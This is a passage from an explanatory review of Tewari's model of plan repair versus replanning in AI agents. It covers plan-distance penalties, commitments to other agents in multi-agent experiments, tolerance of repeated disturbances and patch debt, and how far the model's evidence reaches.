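If changing plans carried no penalty, an agent that could replan easily would have little reason to keep an old plan. In Tewari's model, if replanning is free and σ is zero, a new plan is at least as good as any repair. An agent should then replan after every disturbance, provided the new plan beats the outside option.

Tewari reports that Cushing and Kambhampati argued in 2005 that an agent usually has reason to preserve its old plan only because of other agents. *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, which they wrote with Talamadupula and Smith, explains how other agents come to rely on a plan. Once an agent publishes its plan, others build their own plans on parts of it. For example, the Mars rover Spirit might rely on another rover, Opportunity, to send Spirit's experimental results back to base. If Opportunity changes its plan, it should still meet Spirit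 and pass on the results, but it can take any route.

They also mention reasons that needn't involve anyone else, such as limits on time and money or set-up costs the agent has already paid. A driver who has bought a ferry ticket can use it only by keeping the crossing. The ticket makes the repaired plan cheaper, and a planner can count that saving in the plan's cost. But the agent's own costs don't include other people's reliance, so someone has to add it.

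But σ is a poor measure of reliance, because it counts every changed action equally, whether or not anyone depends on it. *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati, 2014) tests whether keeping a new plan similar to the old one also keeps an agent's commitments to others. In its simulated warehouse, forklifts and transports carry packages from shelves to packagers, but sometimes a package falls off or a vehicle breaks down and needs a tow. The planner then either ignores the old plan, keeps as many of the old actions as it can, or keeps as many of the commitments between agents as it can, such as delivering a package to a packager.

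Talamadupula and colleagues generated 48 problems with up to 12 packages each. Ignoring the old plan was orders of magnitude faster than the other two approaches. Keeping the old actions produced the most similar plans, as expected, but those plans generally broke the most commitments, even more than plans that ignored the old one. They explain that the few actions that changed may have been the ones others relied on. Some unchanged actions may also have stopped fulfilling a commitment because the world had changed.

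The speed results are weaker evidence about repair than they might seem, because the test didn't include algorithms designed for repair. All three approaches used the same general planner, which didn't reuse any of its earlier search. The result about commitments counts more strongly against σ, since it means that an agent that makes sacrifices to keep its actions the same may disrupt others more.

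*Plan Commitment* (Babli, Sapena and Onaindia, 2023) gives an example of how this can happen. One agent has to take a package from one city to another by van. A second agent plans to use the van afterwards for a delivery to a village, on a road trucks can't use. Then the first agent's driver becomes unavailable, and the van turns out to be in a different village nearby. A new driver could fetch the van or take a truck already in the city.

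The truck plan is at a distance of 10 from the original plan, and the van plan is at a distance of 14. If each unit of distance carries a fixed penalty σ, the truck plan is better by 4σ. But if the first agent takes the truck, the second agent finds no van waiting and loses 368 time units. If the first agent fetched the van instead, the second agent's plan would remain intact.

Babli and colleagues propose a measure that compares the objects each plan uses, such as its drivers and vehicles. A new action counts as closest to the old plan if it uses the same objects, and somewhat less close if it uses different objects of the same type. On this measure, the van plan has a distance of 0.40 and the truck plan 0.57, so the agent would fetch the van.

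Sixty trials with two agents in three domains showed that repairing plans this way could reduce both the number of plans the agents had to revise and the time lost when a failure was unavoidable. But each approach used a different planner, so part of the difference may come from the planners. The measure is also a guess about what others need. For example, someone may be waiting for the package to arrive by noon and not care which van brings it.

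If an agent knows what it has promised, it can set a penalty for each promise and penalize a new plan only for the promises it breaks. Talamadupula and colleagues did something close to this in the warehouse, where every broken commitment carried a penalty of 1. This approach would also correct the treatment of giving up in Tewari's model. A driver who cancels the delivery to B breaks a promise to the customer, and the penalty would apply whether the driver replaced the plan or dropped the goal.

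### Repeated failures

An agent may also face a series of small disturbances, none of which stops its plan from working. Tewari models this as a mismatch between the plan and the world that grows with each disturbance and adds to the penalty in every later period. The agent can continue with the plan, repair it, replan or abandon the goal.

If every revision has a cost, the agent should put up with small mismatches. In a version with two periods, let κ be the cost of a revision, θ the cost of the mismatch per period and p the chance that a new disturbance will spoil the plan again before the second period. Revising now saves θ in the first period, and it saves θ again in the second unless there is a new disturbance. The agent should therefore continue with the old plan if

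θ(2 − p) ≤ κ.

If revising the plan carries a penalty of 3 and no new disturbance is likely, the agent should tolerate a mismatch of up to 1.5 per period. If there is a 50 per cent chance of another disturbance, it should tolerate up to 2, because the revised plan may not last. This is another reason for the kind of boldness that helped agents in Tileworld. Tewari proved only for two periods that a higher chance of disturbance should make the agent more tolerant. In simulations of a longer version, more frequent disturbances had this effect in 22 of 25 cases.

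Repairs can also accumulate. Tewari assumes that every repair adds to a "patch debt", which raises the cost of running the plan until the agent makes a new one. In one example, each patch adds 0.09 to the cost of every period, and replanning costs at least 3.45 more than the smallest repair. A fourth patch would bring the extra cost to 0.36 per period. Replanning instead would make up for its higher initial cost in about ten periods, so it makes sense if the agent has much longer than that to go.

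The agent will eventually replan if the debt can grow large enough to outweigh the extra cost of replanning. If the debt levels off below that point, repairing the plan forever can be the best policy. Tewari also acknowledges that some repairs tidy up a plan and reduce the debt. For the truck, a second detour may well make the route worse, but a repair that finds a shorter road would improve it.

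### When to measure the damage

Tewari's rule requires the agent to know how deep the damage is, and finding out can take time or computing power. Measuring the damage is worthwhile only if the result could change the agent's response.

Suppose that in the baseline at σ = 0.25, the damage is equally likely to have a depth of 0.2 or 0.8. Repairing the plan without checking the depth has an average value of (38.0 + 28.2)/2 = 33.1, compared with 31 for replanning. An agent that checks first can repair shallow damage and replan after deep damage, which raises the average to (38.0 + 31)/2 = 34.5. Checking is therefore worthwhile if the check itself reduces that average by less than about 1.4.

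The agent should repair the plan whether the depth is 0.2 or 0.5, so checking which it is has no value. The same is true of 0.8 and 0.9, where the agent should replan either way. Tewari concludes that "always replan" is a sensible habit where failures are predictably deep and a new plan is better than the outside option.

In *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, Fritz and McIlraith point out that the usual practice at the time was to abort the plan and replan after a discrepancy, often unnecessarily. Talamadupula and colleagues describe Fritz and McIlraith's alternative, in which the agent records, for each step, conditions that are sufficient for the plan to remain optimal. After a discrepancy, the agent checks those conditions and makes a new plan only if one of them no longer holds. Most of the work is done before execution, so the check takes less computation when something goes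 wrong.

But the agent can't tell from depth whether its goal is feasible. The driver with 14 litres and the driver with 16 have the same footprint at A, but only the driver with 16 can make both deliveries and get home.

### How much evidence is there?

Tewari tested the model's mathematics with a separate program. In one set of tests, it checked 3,946 random cases at 401 depths each, about 1.6 million evaluations, and found no violation of the results. This is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but since the program used the model's payoffs, it isn't evidence that real agents have costs of this form.

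Tewari also compared the model with the findings of Fox and colleagues and of Yuan and colleagues, but didn't fit any parameters to their data or run new experiments with agents. Tewari's model can explain why replanning overtook repair when several bookings failed at once and the language model was strong. In it, several failures count as deeper damage, and a strong language model lowers the effective cost of replanning. But Tewari estimated where the experiments belonged on the model's map without measuring the depth of damage or the effective cost of replanning, so the agreement is only a weak test.

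Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an AI-focused investment firm, and discloses that the paper's themes could affect the value of investments the author may hold. The proofs don't depend on this, but it is relevant to the paper's advice on how companies should build agents.

An agent could obtain some of the inputs itself by logging the costs of repair and replanning and calculating the footprint from the plan. To estimate how much quality repair loses, it would occasionally have to run both methods on the same failures. A designer has to choose σ and W, and these two numbers largely determine when the agent gives up. In the baseline at σ = 0.25, replanning is worth 31 and the outside option 30. If the designer had valued the outside option at 32, the agent would never replan, and it would abandon the goal whenever the damage was deeper than about 0.6.
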